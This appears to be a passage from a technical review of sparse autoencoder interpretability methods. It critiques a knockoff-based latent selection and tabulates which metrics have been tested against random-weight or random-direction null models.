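Enkhbayar's conclusion that about three quarters of the latents are noise or spurious correlations goes too far. A latent for French text need not predict sentiment, and the L1 penalty may keep only one of several latents that carry the same information. The paper also interprets strongly negative values of *W* as a sign of misleading latents, but the method relies on chance producing such values.

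Knockoffs test whether a latent is associated with a label, so they can't show that the model uses the latent or that training produced it. In a random network, a latent that fires only on the word "terrible" could pass the test. Researchers therefore also need to run the same selection on a random network.

### Which statistics have had a null test

| Statistic | Null model | Result |
|---|---|---|
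| Kurtosis of the residual stream | random rotation | falls to about 3 |
| Vocabulary kurtosis of neurons | model before training | excess near zero, then rises in training |
| Gini of patching effects | random rotation | 0.21, against 0.71 for learned subspaces |
| Explained variance | random weights | little difference in many settings |
| Explained variance | partly random dictionary | ordinary SAEs clearly better |
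| AutoInterp score | random weights | little difference in larger models |
| AutoInterp score | soft-frozen decoder | little difference |
| Sparse probing | partly random dictionary | ordinary SAEs usually better, by a small margin |
| Token entropy | random weights | rises with depth only in trained models |
| Agreement between seeds | random directions | about 0.15 by calculation, against 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M |

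Nobody seems to have tested several other statistics on networks with random weights, including the effective feature count and the MonoSemanticity, Tversky and separability scores. The effective feature count needs this test most. A random transformer whose latents each fire on a single token could have a count in the thousands because the vocabulary is large. A similar count in a trained model would therefore not show that the model had learned thousands of features.

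The Gini of an attribution map has a minimum of about 0.8 for integrated gradients on MNIST with a black baseline. This minimum comes from the black pixels in the images, so we can tell without an experiment that it would also apply to a network with random weights.
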